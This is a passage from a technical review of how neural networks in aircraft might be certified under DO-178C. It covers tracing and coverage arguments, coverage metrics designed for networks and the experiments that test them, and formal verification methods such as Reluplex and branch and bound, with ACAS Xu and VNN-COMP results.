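Dmitriev and colleagues accept the problems with tracing and coverage, but argue that they don't prevent certification at level D. DO-178C has no objectives at that level for low-level requirements or structural coverage. They propose that engineers train the network during system design and then hand it to the software team as a finished design. This idea comes from DO-331, the supplement to DO-178C for software developed from models. The written requirements for the network count as the high-level requirements, and the network itself as the low-level requirements. The software team then tests the program against the written requirements, using normal and abnormal inputs.

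This is a good answer to the claim that the existing guidance can't accommodate any network, but it doesn't answer the argument about unintended behaviour. A company could run the four tests above at level D and never learn about the spike. The guidance allows that risk because a failure at this level has only minor effects.

Level C is harder because it requires tracing and statement coverage. *Runway Sign Classifier* (Dmitriev, Schumann and colleagues, 2023) describes a system designed for that level. The system finds and reads airport signs in camera images, and could warn the crew or brake automatically if the aircraft was about to pass a holding position without permission.

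The system runs two networks side by side. Different people built them, using different network designs and programming languages, and trained them on images from different flight simulators. A separate monitor compares their results and marks the output invalid unless both networks identify the same sign and draw sufficiently similar boxes around it. The area the boxes share, divided by the total area they cover, must be at least 0.32. Two boxes of equal size pass if they share just under half their area. The team chose this threshold to keep the system available more than 95% of the time.

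The team argues that each network only has to meet level D for the whole system to meet level C, because the monitor should stop an error in one network from getting through. The paper analyses 23 objectives that level C adds. The team met 14 of them directly and covered four more by testing the networks rather than the final code. It justified the other five, including those for tracing low-level requirements and for statement coverage, by the use of two networks and a monitor. A related conference talk, *Machine-Learning for Safety Critical Airborne Applications Part II*, claims that this kind of workflow complies with all objectives of the current standards at levels D and C, but that is only true if an authority accepts the architecture in place of the missing evidence.

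Because tracing and coverage can't assure either network, the design is meant to make the consequences harmless. It could well work for the lever example. A second network, trained separately, would be unlikely to have a spike in the same place, and a monitor would detect that one output was 1.61 and the other 0.61.

Everything then depends on how often both networks make the same mistake. The team describes its precautions against this and reports how closely the boxes agreed on test images, but agreement does not measure shared errors. Some shared errors seem likely, because both sets of images follow the same list of conditions. The list includes rain, snow, fog and times of day from dawn to dusk, but not night, so at night both networks would be working outside their training.

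Authorities may also not accept the reasoning. AVSI cautions that engineers mainly justify redundancy as protection against hardware failures, and that these strategies may need to change for learned components. Bezzecchi and colleagues report that EASA doesn't currently allow a lower level for a learned component simply because it is part of a larger system. That appears to rule out the step from level C to level D, at least in Europe.

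### Tracing requirements to the training data

Since nobody can trace requirements to a network's weights, Aravantinos and Diehl suggest tracing them to the training data instead. A requirement such as "recognize obstacles in an urban context" is too general for this, as it would apply to every image. They propose dividing the context into parts, such as one-way streets and roundabouts, and linking each image to the part it represents. A part with very few images would indicate a gap in the data. They would also link each version of the network to the previous one, with a measurement showing the improvement, so that a reviewer could at least follow the engineers' decisions.

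The runway sign team applied the first of these ideas in a tool that links tagged images to written data requirements. In one set of 552 images, the tool found 48 with snow. *Framework for Certification of AI-Based Systems* (Gariel, Shimanuki and colleagues, 2023), from the aviation company Xwing, proposes tracking the code, the trained network and the test results together with the requirements and data, so that engineers could reconstruct how they produced any version of the network.

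These records restore part of what traceability does for ordinary software. They can show that someone forgot to collect data for a required condition and help engineers find the cause of an error. But they cover only what went into training, so they don't show what the network learned from it. Aravantinos and Diehl published their paper with the reviews from a conference that had rejected it, and one reviewer objected that the tracing gives no confidence that the trained network will meet its requirements.

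The lever example supports the reviewer. Suppose the engineers train the network on the 51 evenly spaced positions, with the correct output for each, and trace each one to the requirement. The network with the spike fits all 51 examples perfectly, so a training program that measured only the error on those examples would have no error left to correct.

### Treating the weights as configuration data

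DO-178C has rules for a "parameter data item", a file that changes what software does without changing its code. Configuration tables are a typical example, and a table of weights seems to fit the description. Aravantinos and Diehl also regard weights as values in memory rather than as code. Treating weights as parameter data corrects the mistake of looking for a network's behaviour in its code, because it requires engineers to verify the data as well.

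But DO-178C requires engineers to verify all the behaviour that results from the file's contents. Dmitriev and colleagues consider this practical for small, simple sets of parameters but impossible for large networks, so they don't use these rules in their proposal.

AVSI recommends the more modest step of freezing the weights after training and keeping them under configuration control. This ensures that the aircraft carries the same network the engineers tested. The precaution is useful, but the frozen network would still contain the spike.

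Verifying all the behaviour of a table of weights sounds more like a task for proof than for testing. Proof may be feasible for small networks. Cofer would allow a network with only a few numerical inputs of known range at any level up to A, provided that the company followed a full process for managing the data and training. The company would also have to justify the absence of unintended behaviour, using formal methods, other mathematical reasoning or extremely dense testing. Cofer doesn't expect complex networks to meet these conditions yet.

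To make that justification manageable, Cofer divides unintended behaviour into three kinds: wrong answers between the training examples, large changes in output after small changes in input, and poor behaviour near the edge of the operational design domain. The spike fits the first two. Engineers could guard against it without knowing where it was by requiring that the output never change more than twice as fast as the input. Near 0.60 the output changes 101 times as fast, so the network would fail this requirement. The requirement would exclude narrow spikes of this height anywhere between 0 and 1, but it would not catch every fault, since a network that always returned half of x would meet it.

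## Experiments on coverage measures designed for neural networks

Code coverage shows very little about a network's weights, so in 2017 researchers began measuring coverage of the network itself. They hoped that tests with higher coverage would find more faults, as engineers expect of ordinary software. Several groups then ran experiments to check this.

### Neuron coverage

Researchers usually call the units of a network neurons. The first measure, neuron coverage, came with DeepXplore, a testing tool that Pei, Cao and colleagues published in 2017. It is the share of units that at least one test activates:

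neuron coverage = (units whose output exceeds *t* in at least one test) ÷ (all units)

Neuron coverage depends on the threshold *t*, which the tester chooses. If the tests push four of a network's six units above 0 but only one of them above 0.75, coverage is 67% with the lower threshold and 17% with the higher one. The gap can be much wider in practice. *Is Neuron Coverage a Meaningful Measure for Testing Deep Neural Networks?* (Harel-Canada, Wang and colleagues, 2020) ran ordinary test images through eight networks, scaling the outputs in each layer to lie between 0 and 1. Average coverage was 86% with a threshold of 0 and 1.2% with a threshold of 0.75. To require a certain level of neuron coverage, an authority would first have to pick a threshold, and an aircraft's requirements give no basis for choosing one.

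Neuron coverage is easy to satisfy when the threshold is low. Sekhon and Fleming (2019), in *Towards Improved Testing For Deep Learning*, cite an experiment in which 25 random inputs achieved nearly 100% neuron coverage, and they still found new corner cases after coverage was complete. In the lever network with the hidden spike, four tests also switched on all the units but missed the fault.

### Finer measures of each unit's output

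In 2018, Ma, Juefei-Xu and colleagues proposed a set of finer measures called DeepGauge. *Correlations between Deep Neural Network Model Coverage Criteria and Model Quality* (Yan, Tao and colleagues, 2020) gives formulas for them. Most start from each unit's lowest and highest outputs on the training data. Suppose one unit's outputs ranged from 0 to 8 on that data, and three tests produce outputs of 1, 3 and 9.

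| Measure | What it counts | Result for this unit |
| --- | --- | --- |
| *k*-multisection coverage | Sections reached, after dividing the training range into *k* equal parts | 2 of 4, if *k* = 4 |
| Boundary coverage | Regions reached above and below the training range | 1 of 2 |
| Strong activation coverage | Units pushed above their training range | Covered |
| Top-*k* coverage | Units that were among the *k* largest in their layer in some test | Depends on the other units |

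For the whole network, each measure adds up these counts over all units and divides by the maximum total, which tests may be unable to reach. ReLU never outputs a value below zero, so no test can push this unit below its training range, and its boundary coverage cannot exceed one half.

Whether multisection coverage would expose the fault in the lever network depends on *k*, the number of sections. The first unit's output ranges from 0 to 0.40. With ten sections, the whole fault falls in the lowest section, which a test with the lever at 0 already covers. With 100 sections, full coverage requires a test in which the unit's output is between 0.008 and 0.012. The lever must then be between 0.608 and 0.612, where the network breaks its requirement, so the test would expose the fault.

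Full coverage of a network with a single input would take about 100 tests, which are closely spaced values of that input. A network with four inputs might also reach full coverage with a few hundred tests, because the measure is computed for each unit separately. A few hundred tests would be far too few to sample the combinations of four inputs as finely.

### Criteria modelled on MC/DC

In *Structural Test Coverage Criteria for Deep Neural Networks*, Sun, Huang and colleagues adapted the idea behind MC/DC that tests should show each condition independently affecting its decision. They treat a unit as a decision and the units feeding it from the previous layer as its conditions. Their closest match to MC/DC is sign-sign coverage, in which two tests cover a pair of connected units if the earlier unit switches on or off between the tests, no other unit in its layer switches, and the later unit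 switches too.

One of their examples has three units, A, B and C, feeding a unit D, which computes 2A − 7B + C before ReLU. The table shows each unit's value before ReLU. A unit counts as on if this value is zero or more.

| Network inputs | A | B | C | D |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.1 and 0 | 0.4 (on) | 0 (on) | −0.1 (off) | 0.8 (on) |
| 0 and −1 | −1 (off) | 2 (on) | −1 (off) | −14 (off) |

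A switches, B and C don't, and D switches, so the two tests cover the pair A and D. But D switches off because B, which has a weight of −7, rises from 0 to 2 and brings D down to −14. If only A had switched off, D would have been 0, which still counts as on. The criterion prevents the other units from switching but lets their values change, so it doesn't isolate the effect of one unit as MC/DC isolates the effect of one condition.

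The other three criteria also count large changes in value. For example, value-sign coverage requires that the later unit switches and the value of one unit in the earlier layer changes by a sufficiently large amount, but that no unit in the earlier layer switches. The developer has to decide what "sufficiently large" means. In their experiments, Sun and colleagues required the later unit's value to at least double for one criterion and to grow at least fivefold for another.

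The criteria were tested on image classifiers, and each adversarial example found counted as a failure. An adversarial example is an image altered so slightly that it should keep its label, but the network gives it a different one. On ten small networks trained on MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, the test-generation tool reached sign-sign coverage of 87% to 100%, and 6% to 19% of the test pairs it generated contained an adversarial example.

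A second experiment is better evidence for the criteria. Sun and colleagues measured coverage using only images of the digit 0, then added the 1s, the 2s and so on. Neuron coverage exceeded 90% with zeros alone, so it could not show that the other nine digits were missing. Sign-sign coverage rose steadily with each added digit, and most pairs were still uncovered after all 10,000 images. Engineers could therefore take a low sign-sign score as a sign that their tests lack variety.

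### Whether higher coverage finds more faults

*Structural Coverage Criteria for Neural Networks Could Be Misleading*, a short paper by Li, Ma and colleagues (2019), gave an early reason to doubt these coverage measures. Li and colleagues observe that the finer measures divide a network's behaviour into a huge number of small compartments. Adversarial examples turn up throughout these compartments, while natural images occupy few of them. A tool that deliberately alters images to cause errors will therefore find errors almost wherever it searches. They argue that the failures reported in earlier work probably came from this adversarial search and not from the high coverage.

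Harel-Canada and colleagues tested the link on a larger scale. They used six networks that classified images and two that predicted steering angles from road scenes. They started with sets of 100 images and altered them to cause errors, using two standard attack algorithms. To raise coverage, they added a term to each algorithm that favored activating units more evenly. They produced 2,095 test sets by varying the strength of this term and other settings.

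Neuron coverage had a strong positive correlation with the share of images that the network got wrong in only two of the 64 combinations of network, attack and threshold. In 33 combinations, the correlation was negative. Both strong positive correlations came from the same network under the same attack, and the corresponding correlations under the other attack were slightly negative.

Harel-Canada and colleagues conclude that raising coverage makes it harder to build an effective set of tests. The evidence that coverage does harm is weaker than the evidence that it doesn't reliably predict how effective tests are. Most of the average correlations are close to zero, and the attack algorithm optimized for errors and coverage together, so giving more weight to coverage left less for errors. The attacks' average success rate fell from 65% without the coverage term to 35% with the term at its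 highest weight, and this trade-off could explain some of the negative correlations.

Raising coverage also distorted the tests. In one set of digits, coverage rose by about 40%, but the network then labelled 45% of the images as 8, apparently because eights activate more units than other digits. The paper gives a hypothetical example of a driving network in which one unit responds to vehicles and another to stop signs. A single image containing both would cover both units, so the coverage measure would give the tester no reason to try a stop sign on an empty road.

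*Black-Box Testing of Deep Neural Networks Through Test Case Diversity* (2021) avoids the trade-off between errors and coverage by scoring selected subsets of tests instead of altering images to raise coverage. It compared seven coverage measures with the number of faults found, across six combinations of network and dataset and five test set sizes. From these 210 comparisons, it too concluded that coverage is not a good indicator of fault detection.

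### Whether higher coverage goes with better networks

When engineers find a bug in ordinary software, they fix it, so tests that reach more of the code should eventually lead to a better program. Yan and colleagues tested whether higher coverage also led to better neural networks, using eight image classifiers trained on handwritten digits, small colour photographs or house numbers. They added the 250 altered images that raised coverage most to the training data, retrained the network, and repeated the process until they had added 2,500 images. Coverage kept rising, but the networks' resistance to attack went up and down. Most of the correlations between coverage and the measures of robustness were low. Dong, Zhang and colleagues (2019) had already trained 100 networks to study the same question and reported a similar result in *There is Limited Correlation between Coverage and Robustness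 for Deep Neural Networks*.

Yan and colleagues also compared two ways of finding failures. DeepHunter blurs, rotates, brightens or otherwise changes images, using coverage to guide its search. Projected gradient descent (PGD) instead uses the network's weights to calculate which small change to each pixel would most increase the network's error, makes that change, and repeats. DeepHunter caused errors with 62% to 94% of its images, depending on the network, and PGD with 89% to 100%. DeepHunter did better on only one of the eight networks.

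PGD also changed individual pixels much less, but Yan and colleagues accept that this comparison is unfair to DeepHunter, because rotating an image changes many pixels a lot without changing what it shows.

The two methods found different weaknesses. After retraining on the coverage-guided images, the three house-number networks were 5 to 7 percentage points more accurate on images of that kind, but still misclassified almost every image under PGD. Retraining against PGD raised their accuracy under that attack from zero to between 45% and 51%, but lowered their accuracy on the coverage-guided images by about 5 points.

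Yang, Shi and colleagues (2022) repeated and extended this work in *Revisiting Neuron Coverage Metrics and Quality of Deep Neural Networks*. They confirmed that the gradient-based method outperforms coverage-guided testing, and that retraining on adversarial examples doesn't repair the defects that coverage-guided testing finds.

### Guiding a search and deciding when to stop

Engineers could use a coverage measure to guide a search for failures or to decide when they have tested enough. The experiments give limited support to the first use. Coverage-guided tools find failures, including some that gradient-based attacks miss, so a developer may reasonably run both. The coverage guidance may not be the reason, though, since blurring and rotating images could find the same failures without it. Yan and colleagues compared DeepHunter with PGD, a gradient-based attack, but the two differ in how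 they alter images as well as in their use of coverage, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of coverage. A fairer test would run DeepHunter with and without its coverage guidance.

The evidence is against the second use, the one that matters for certification. When Yan and colleagues modified the gradient-based attack to limit changes in coverage, it still succeeded almost every time. They also found it relatively easy to cause failures in networks whose coverage was already complete.

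A comparison by Sun and colleagues points to the same conclusion, although they present it in support of their criteria. They tested a larger and a smaller network on the same digits, looking at pairs of units in particular parts of each. Sign-sign coverage was almost the same, at 99.7% for the larger network and 100% for the smaller, but the smaller network did worse, with 7.6% of the tests exposing adversarial examples, compared with 1.6% for the larger.

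A defender of coverage measures for neural networks could reply that code coverage is held to no higher standard. Harel-Canada and colleagues cite a 2014 study by Inozemtseva and Holmes, which found that code coverage is not strongly correlated with how well tests detect faults. Yan and colleagues disagree, citing many older studies that link code coverage to software quality. If Inozemtseva and Holmes are right, a weak correlation is not enough to disqualify a measure for networks.

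DO-178C uses structural coverage mainly to expose unexplained code, not to predict faults. If a coverage report shows that a network's 212th unit never exceeded 0.5, a reviewer can't tell whether a requirement is missing, a test is missing, or the unit doesn't matter. The reviewer would have this problem even if the coverage measure predicted faults well.

### Later attempts to improve the measures

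Researchers have tried to meet some of these objections. *Importance-Driven Deep Learning System Testing* (Gerasimou, Eniser and colleagues, 2020) criticizes neuron coverage for treating all units alike, however little they affect the result. Its method, DeepImportance, works back through the layers from each network output to calculate how much each unit contributed, then selects the most influential units. It groups each selected unit's output values into clusters and counts how many combinations of clusters the tests reach. Six units with three clusters each would give 3⁶ = 729 combinations.

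They report that the measure reflects the ability to find defects, because it distinguishes ordinary test sets from sets with adversarial examples. This shows that the measure responds to unusual images, but not that a test set with a high score is sufficient. Such results need careful checking, because Yan and colleagues found that one DeepGauge measure, which counts distinct patterns among the most active units, rose almost equally whether they added adversarial or ordinary images. It therefore mostly reflected the number of images.

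*Path Analysis for Effective Fault Localization in Deep Neural Networks* (2023) reports a more favourable result. In every network studied, tests that covered more of the pathways identified as critical also failed more often. This supports using such pathways to look for faults, but not to decide when to stop testing, because a high failure rate is hardly a sign that testing is complete.

Yan et al. (2020) took a different approach and were also more positive. They found that structural and non-structural coverage measures complement each other, and identified situations in which existing measures are useful.

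Yuan, Pang and Wang (2021), in *Revisiting Neuron Coverage for DNN Testing*, moved from measuring single units to measuring whole layers. They set out eight requirements for a good coverage measure and proposed Neural Coverage, which describes how a layer's outputs are distributed. A critical review, *Revisiting "Revisiting Neuron Coverage for DNN Testing"* (2026), objects that Neural Coverage departs from two basic principles: adding a test should never lower coverage, and running the same tests in a different order should not change it.

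Measures of spread can easily break the first principle. The values 0 and 10 have a variance of 25, but adding a test with the value 5 reduces it to about 17. An auditor could hardly accept a score that a company might improve by deleting or reordering tests. The review also questions the experiments behind Neural Coverage, particularly how they established which sets of tests were really better. Researchers therefore still disagreed in 2026 about what a coverage measure for networks should do.

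### How far the results apply to aircraft

Most of this evidence comes from networks that classify small images. Yan and colleagues acknowledge that their results may not hold for other networks or settings. Harel-Canada and colleagues included two steering networks, but they did not test an avionics network, and neither did Yan and colleagues or Sun and colleagues.

The failures are also artificial. An attack algorithm searches for a harmful combination of pixel changes that a camera might never produce, so a count of adversarial examples doesn't show how often a network would fail in flight. Some of the altered images were useless even as tests. Harel-Canada and colleagues found that DeepXplore and a similar tool, DeepTest, had turned many road scenes completely white while keeping the original steering angle as the right answer.

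A network that estimates stopping distance takes four numerical inputs and outputs a distance instead of a label. We can't tell from these experiments whether coverage would predict its faults better or worse than it does for image networks. Anyone who proposes such a measure for certification should still have to show that it predicts faults, because these measures have mostly failed where researchers have tested them.

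### Covering the input domain instead

Another approach is to measure how much of the network's input domain the tests cover, ignoring the network's structure. Sun and colleagues mention two early versions, both from 2018. Cheng, Huang and Yasuoka divided the input space into a finite number of parts using scenario attributes chosen for the application. Ashmore and Hill's "boxing clever" technique divided it into representative boxes based on how the training data were distributed.

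For the stopping-distance network, engineers could divide speed into five bands, brake temperature into four and mass into three, and treat wet and dry runways separately. This gives 5 × 4 × 3 × 2 = 120 cells, and coverage is the share of cells that contain a test. With more inputs, the number of cells soon becomes too large to test. Engineers could then require only that the tests include every pairing of categories from two different inputs, such as each speed band with each temperature band, which would take at least 20 tests in this example.

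People can understand what an empty cell means, unlike an inactive unit. If no test covers a heavy aircraft with hot brakes on a wet runway, engineers know which test to add and can trace it to the operational design domain. The cells also stay the same when engineers retrain the network, so they can compare coverage between versions.

This makes domain coverage a better guide to missing tests than neuron coverage, but it depends on choosing the right attributes. If rubber deposits on the runway affect braking and nobody listed them as an attribute, tests could fill every cell without including a runway with deposits.

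Tests can also fill every cell and still miss faults in the network itself. If engineers divided the lever's travel into ten equal bands, a test at 0.65 would cover the band from 0.6 to 0.7 but miss the spike at 0.61. One test can represent a whole cell only if the network behaves similarly throughout it, and engineers can't determine whether it does by counting cells.

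## How a network is checked over a whole range of inputs and how far the methods reach

A test of the lever network gives its output at one position. A verifier calculates with whole ranges of positions, so it can also establish what happens between the tests. The question takes nearly the same form for every tool:

for every x in X, f(x) lies in Y

Here f is the network, X is a set of inputs and Y is the set of acceptable outputs. For the lever, X runs from 0 to 1 and Y contains every number up to 1.2. With several inputs, X is usually a box that gives each input a lower and an upper limit.

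Verifiers check whether any x in X gives an output outside Y. Such an x is a counterexample, and anyone can confirm it by running the network. If a sound verifier shows that no such x exists, it has proved the property. Often, though, the verifier runs out of time before it can do either.

The value of a proof depends heavily on the input set X. A whole-domain property covers every input the component may receive in service, while local robustness covers only small changes around one chosen input. The engineers tested the lever network at positions 0, 0.3, 0.9 and 1. A verifier could prove that moving the lever by up to 0.05 from any of these positions changes the output by no more than 0.05. Together, the four proofs would cover 30% of the lever's travel, but not position 0.61, where the network breaks its requirement.

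### Putting bounds on the output

The simplest method follows a range of values through the network, much as abstract interpretation does for ordinary code. If x lies between 0 and 1, then x − 0.60 lies between −0.60 and 0.40, so the first ReLU's output lies between 0 and 0.40. The second ReLU's output lies between 0 and 0.39, and the third's between 0 and 0.38. The final sum can't be lower than −200 × 0.39 = −78 or higher than 1 + 100 × 0.40 + 100 × 0.38 = 79.

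These interval bounds are sound, since the output never leaves the range from −78 to 79, but they are too wide to check a limit of 1.2. The calculation ignores that all three ReLUs depend on the same lever. An output of 79 would require the lever to be at 1 for the first and third ReLUs and no higher than 0.61 for the second.

Linear relaxation keeps some of that connection by bounding each ReLU with straight lines instead of constants. Suppose a ReLU's input z can range from a negative number l to a positive number u. Its output never rises above the straight line that goes from 0 at l to u at u, and it never falls below αz, for any α between 0 and 1. On the lever network, this means that the first ReLU is at most 0.40x, the third is at most 0.38x, and the second is at least α(x − 0.61). Therefore:

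f(x) ≤ x + 40x + 38x − 200α(x − 0.61) = 79x − 200α(x − 0.61)

With α = 0, the highest value is again 79. With α = 0.395, the terms in x cancel and the bound is 48.19 for every position of the lever. This is still 40 times too high to prove the requirement.

Both methods are fast but incomplete. The engineers can't tell from a bound of 48.19 whether the network is faulty or the calculation is too crude.

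### Splitting the problem by which ReLUs are on

Once we know which ReLUs are on, the network reduces to a single linear formula. Three ReLUs have eight on-off patterns, but four of those patterns are impossible here. For example, the second ReLU can't be on while the first is off, because the lever would have to be both above 0.61 and below 0.60. The other four patterns each apply over one part of the lever's travel. The last two columns of the table show the same network with its three large weights divided by ten.

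| Lever position | ReLUs on | Output | Highest output | Output, smaller weights | Highest output, smaller weights |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 to 0.60 | None | x | 0.60 | x | 0.60 |
| 0.60 to 0.61 | First | 101x − 60 | 1.61 | 11x − 6 | 0.71 |
| 0.61 to 0.62 | First and second | 62 − 99x | 1.61 | 6.2 − 9x | 0.71 |
| 0.62 to 1 | All three | x | 1 | x | 1 |

A straight line is highest at one end of its range, so these values are exact. The original network's maximum is 1.61, at x = 0.61. A verifier that works this way shows that the requirement fails and returns the position that 51 evenly spaced tests missed.

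With the smaller weights, the network's maximum output is 1, and the verifier has proved that the output never exceeds 1.2. But at x = 0.61 the network outputs 0.71 instead of 0.61. The engineers would not learn this from the proof, because their requirement only sets an upper limit. If they also required the output to stay within 0.05 of the input, the verifier would return a counterexample near 0.61.

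### Leaving the cases to a solver

Listing all the patterns works for three ReLUs but not for 300, which have about 2 × 10⁹⁰. Engineers can instead describe the network as a set of constraints and give these to a general-purpose solver designed to avoid examining most of the patterns.

One such approach is mixed-integer programming, in which some variables must be whole numbers. A ReLU with input z and output y gets two switches, `on` and `off`, each of which is 0 or 1:

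```
on + off = 1
y >= 0
-M * off <= z - y <= M * off
y <= M * on
z <= M * on
```

M is a number larger than any value that can occur in the network. If `on` is 1, the third line forces y to equal z. If `off` is 1, the other lines force y to be 0 and z to be at most 0. The solver searches for an input that satisfies every ReLU's constraints and violates the requirement.

Satisfiability modulo theories, or SMT, combines a search through logical cases with a procedure for arithmetic. An SMT solver can treat a ReLU as an if-then-else statement, but it may have to work through a huge number of cases. *Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) presented an SMT solver designed for ReLU networks. It extends the simplex method, a standard procedure that adjusts the values of variables until they satisfy a set of linear constraints. The solver lets a ReLU's input and output temporarily violate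 the ReLU function and corrects them later.

The worked example is a network that computes r(x) + r(−x). The question is whether an input between 0 and 1 can give an output between 0.5 and 1. The check starts with every value at 0.

1. The output is too low, so the solver raises it to 0.5, and raises the first ReLU's output to match.
2. The first ReLU's input is still 0, which contradicts its output, so the solver raises that input to 0.5.
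3. The network's input x must then be 0.5 as well, which makes the second ReLU's input −0.5. Its output is already 0, as it should be.

All the values are now consistent, and the solver has found its answer without splitting any ReLU into cases. In the experiments, Reluplex split a ReLU only after repairing it five times.

Katz and colleagues compared Reluplex with five general-purpose solvers on eight simple problems about networks with 300 ReLUs, with a four-hour limit on each problem. Two SMT solvers solved none, and two others solved two each. Gurobi, a commercial solver which they used on the mixed-integer version, solved three. It was quick when it didn't need to split into cases and ran out of time whenever it did. Reluplex solved all eight in at most 93 seconds each.

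### Branch and bound

The best current verifiers combine bounds with splitting, in a procedure called branch and bound. They first calculate bounds for the whole of X. If those bounds are too loose to prove the requirement, the verifiers split the problem in two and calculate new bounds for each part. The bounds become tighter because more of the ReLUs are definitely on or definitely off in a smaller part. The verifiers set aside every part where the bounds prove the requirement and keep splitting the rest.

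The lever network with the smaller weights needs only one split. Linear relaxation over the whole range gives an upper bound of 5.37, which is above the limit of 1.2. The verifier can then split on the second ReLU, which switches on at position 0.61. Below that position, the second and third ReLUs are off, and linear relaxation of the first gives a bound of 0.71. Above it, the first and second are on, and relaxation of the third gives a bound of 1. Both bounds are below the limit, so the proof is complete after two cases instead of four.

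A verifier can split either the input ranges or the ReLUs. Halving the range of each of five inputs produces 32 boxes, which is manageable. Doing the same for the 3,072 inputs of a small colour image would produce 2³⁰⁷² boxes. PyRAT, a verifier from the French research institute CEA, therefore splits the inputs of small networks and the ReLUs of larger ones, according to *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026).

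The winner of that competition, α,β-CROWN, is named partly for the α in the linear relaxation. It uses a graphics processor to search all layers at once for the values of α that give the tightest bounds. The β refers to a way of including the on-off decisions from earlier splits when calculating the bounds. The tool also adds further constraints to tighten the bounds and uses mixed-integer programming on smaller networks.

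Several tools look for a counterexample before they attempt a proof, because finding one often takes little computation. For example, the verifier NNV first tests a fixed number of sample inputs. If none violates the property, it calculates rough bounds, then tighter ones, and finally the exact set of outputs if that is feasible.

The competition results also show how much splitting helps. One entry, SuperSimple, is a deliberately basic tool that runs a gradient-based attack and then linear relaxation, with no splitting. It settled 92 of 186 questions about aircraft collision avoidance, while three of the tools that split the problem settled all 186.

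### Why no verifier is fast on every network

Katz and colleagues show that deciding whether a ReLU network has a counterexample is NP-complete. A proposed counterexample is quick to check, but finding one is at least as hard as solving any of a large family of difficult problems. One of these is 3-SAT, which asks whether some choice of true and false values satisfies every clause in a list, where each clause has a form such as "a or b or not c".

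The proof turns any such formula into a network. With 1 for true and 0 for false, a single ReLU can evaluate the example clause:

1 − r(1 − (a + b + (1 − c)))

The result for each clause is 1 if at least one part of the clause is true, and 0 otherwise. The last layer adds up these results. With *n* clauses, the property "the sum is always less than *n*" has a counterexample exactly when some choice of values makes the whole formula true. A verifier that was fast on every network would therefore also be fast on every 3-SAT problem, and no such method is known.

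The network's inputs can take any value from 0 to 1, so the proof must also exclude the values in between. The formula Katz and colleagues give for this step doesn't work as printed, because it allows 0.5. The theorem still holds, because the mistake is easy to repair. The expression x − r(2x − 1) equals x up to 0.5 and 1 − x after that, so requiring it to be 0 leaves only 0 and 1.

NP-completeness describes the worst case, and real networks are often much easier to verify. Katz and colleagues found that Reluplex could often determine the state of all the ReLUs after splitting about 10% of them. But engineers can't reliably predict how long a proof will take, and the difficulty doesn't depend only on what the network computes. Ladner and colleagues describe Relusplitter, a tool that rewrites a network to make it harder to verify without changing its outputs. After a company retrains its network,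 a proof that used to take minutes might no longer finish.

### ACAS Xu and the first large proofs

Much of the research on verification uses networks from ACAS X, a family of collision avoidance systems intended to succeed TCAS, which large airliners carry today. ACAS Xu, the version for uncrewed aircraft, can advise the aircraft to turn left or right. Its developers calculated the best advice for many encounters and stored the results in a table.

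The table is too large for typical avionics. *On the Applicability of Safety Nets* reports that it takes up more than 2 gigabytes, even after the developers reduced it by a factor of about 180. Recent flight management computers have 512 megabytes of memory. Researchers therefore trained 45 small networks to imitate the table in less than 3 megabytes, and later designs add a small table of corrections. The networks that Katz and colleagues verified were an early prototype.

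Each network has 300 ReLUs in six layers and takes five inputs: the distance to the other aircraft (the intruder), its direction, its relative heading, and the speeds of the two aircraft. The network scores five advisories, "clear of conflict" and a weak or strong turn to either side, and the system selects the one with the lowest score. Each combination of the previous advisory (five possible values) and the time until the aircraft lose vertical separation (nine values) has its own network.

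Developers had tested the system in 1.5 million simulated encounters. Katz and colleagues instead used Reluplex to try to prove ten properties. The times in the table are totals for all the networks on which Reluplex finished.

| No. | Property | Proved | Refuted | Ran out of time | Total time |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | Distant, much slower intruder: the score for "clear of conflict" stays below a limit | 41 | 0 | 4 | 4.6 days |
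| 2 | Same situation: "clear of conflict" is never the worst option | 1 | 35 | 0 | 23 hours |
| 3 | Intruder straight ahead and approaching: never "clear of conflict" | 42 | 0 | 0 | 8 hours |
| 4 | Slower intruder straight ahead, moving away: never "clear of conflict" | 42 | 0 | 0 | 3.5 hours |
| 5 | Near intruder approaching from the left: strong right turn | 1 | 0 | 0 | 5 hours |
| 6 | Intruder sufficiently far away: "clear of conflict" | 1 | 0 | 0 | 2.1 days |
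| 7 | Large vertical separation: never a strong turn | 0 | 0 | 1 | Not finished |
| 8 | Large vertical separation, previous advice weak left: the same again or "clear of conflict" | 0 | 1 | 0 | 11 hours |
| 9 | Nearby intruder, previous advice weak right: strong left turn | 1 | 0 | 0 | 28 hours |
| 10 | Intruder far away: "clear of conflict" | 1 | 0 | 0 | 5.5 hours |

The refutations had different causes. For property 8, Reluplex found an encounter in which the network disagreed with the table. Simulations had already revealed this discrepancy, and the developers planned to correct it by retraining. For property 2, the property itself was wrong. The networks strongly tend to repeat their previous advice, even when the intruder is far away, and on reflection this was acceptable. People will still need to make this kind of judgement if proofs replace tests.

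Each of the ten properties covers every encounter that meets its stated condition, so it is much stronger than a claim about individual test points. But some of the conditions are very narrow. Property 3 applies only if the intruder is between 1,500 and 1,800 feet away, within about 3.4 degrees of straight ahead, and flying almost directly towards the aircraft, with both flying fast. This is about one part in 40 million of the full range of the five inputs. Only property 7 covers a network's entire input range, and Reluplex ran out of time on it.

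Katz and colleagues also proved local robustness around a few arbitrarily chosen encounters, but the proofs took much longer as the range of input changes grew. For one encounter, a proof covering changes of up to 0.01 in the network's inputs took six seconds, and one covering changes of up to 0.1 took four hours.

Robustness can also be defined over the whole input domain, so that any two sufficiently similar inputs must give similar outputs. A verifier can check this by comparing two copies of the network, but this doubles the number of ReLUs, and the inputs are no longer confined to a small region. Reluplex worked for this check only on small networks.

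### What verifiers could do by 2026

Researchers have held VNN-COMP, the competition for network verifiers, every year since 2020. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner et al., 2025) reports eight teams and 25 sets of questions. In 2026, there were eleven teams and 30 sets. The organisers run every tool on rented computers of equal cost, and whoever proposes a set of questions chooses the time limit for each question. A correct answer earns 10 points and a wrong one loses 150.

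The ACAS Xu properties are still part of the competition, but they are no longer difficult for the best tools. The organisers now check the first four properties on all 45 networks and the others on one network each, which makes 186 questions, each with a 116-second limit. α,β-CROWN, PyRAT and a newcomer, Vibecheck, settled all of them, including property 7. Some of the improvement comes from faster hardware. At this speed, engineers at an avionics company could repeat proofs like these every time they retrain a network.

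The next table shows α,β-CROWN's results on seven sets of questions. Parameters are a network's weights, so their count measures its size. The time limits are averages.

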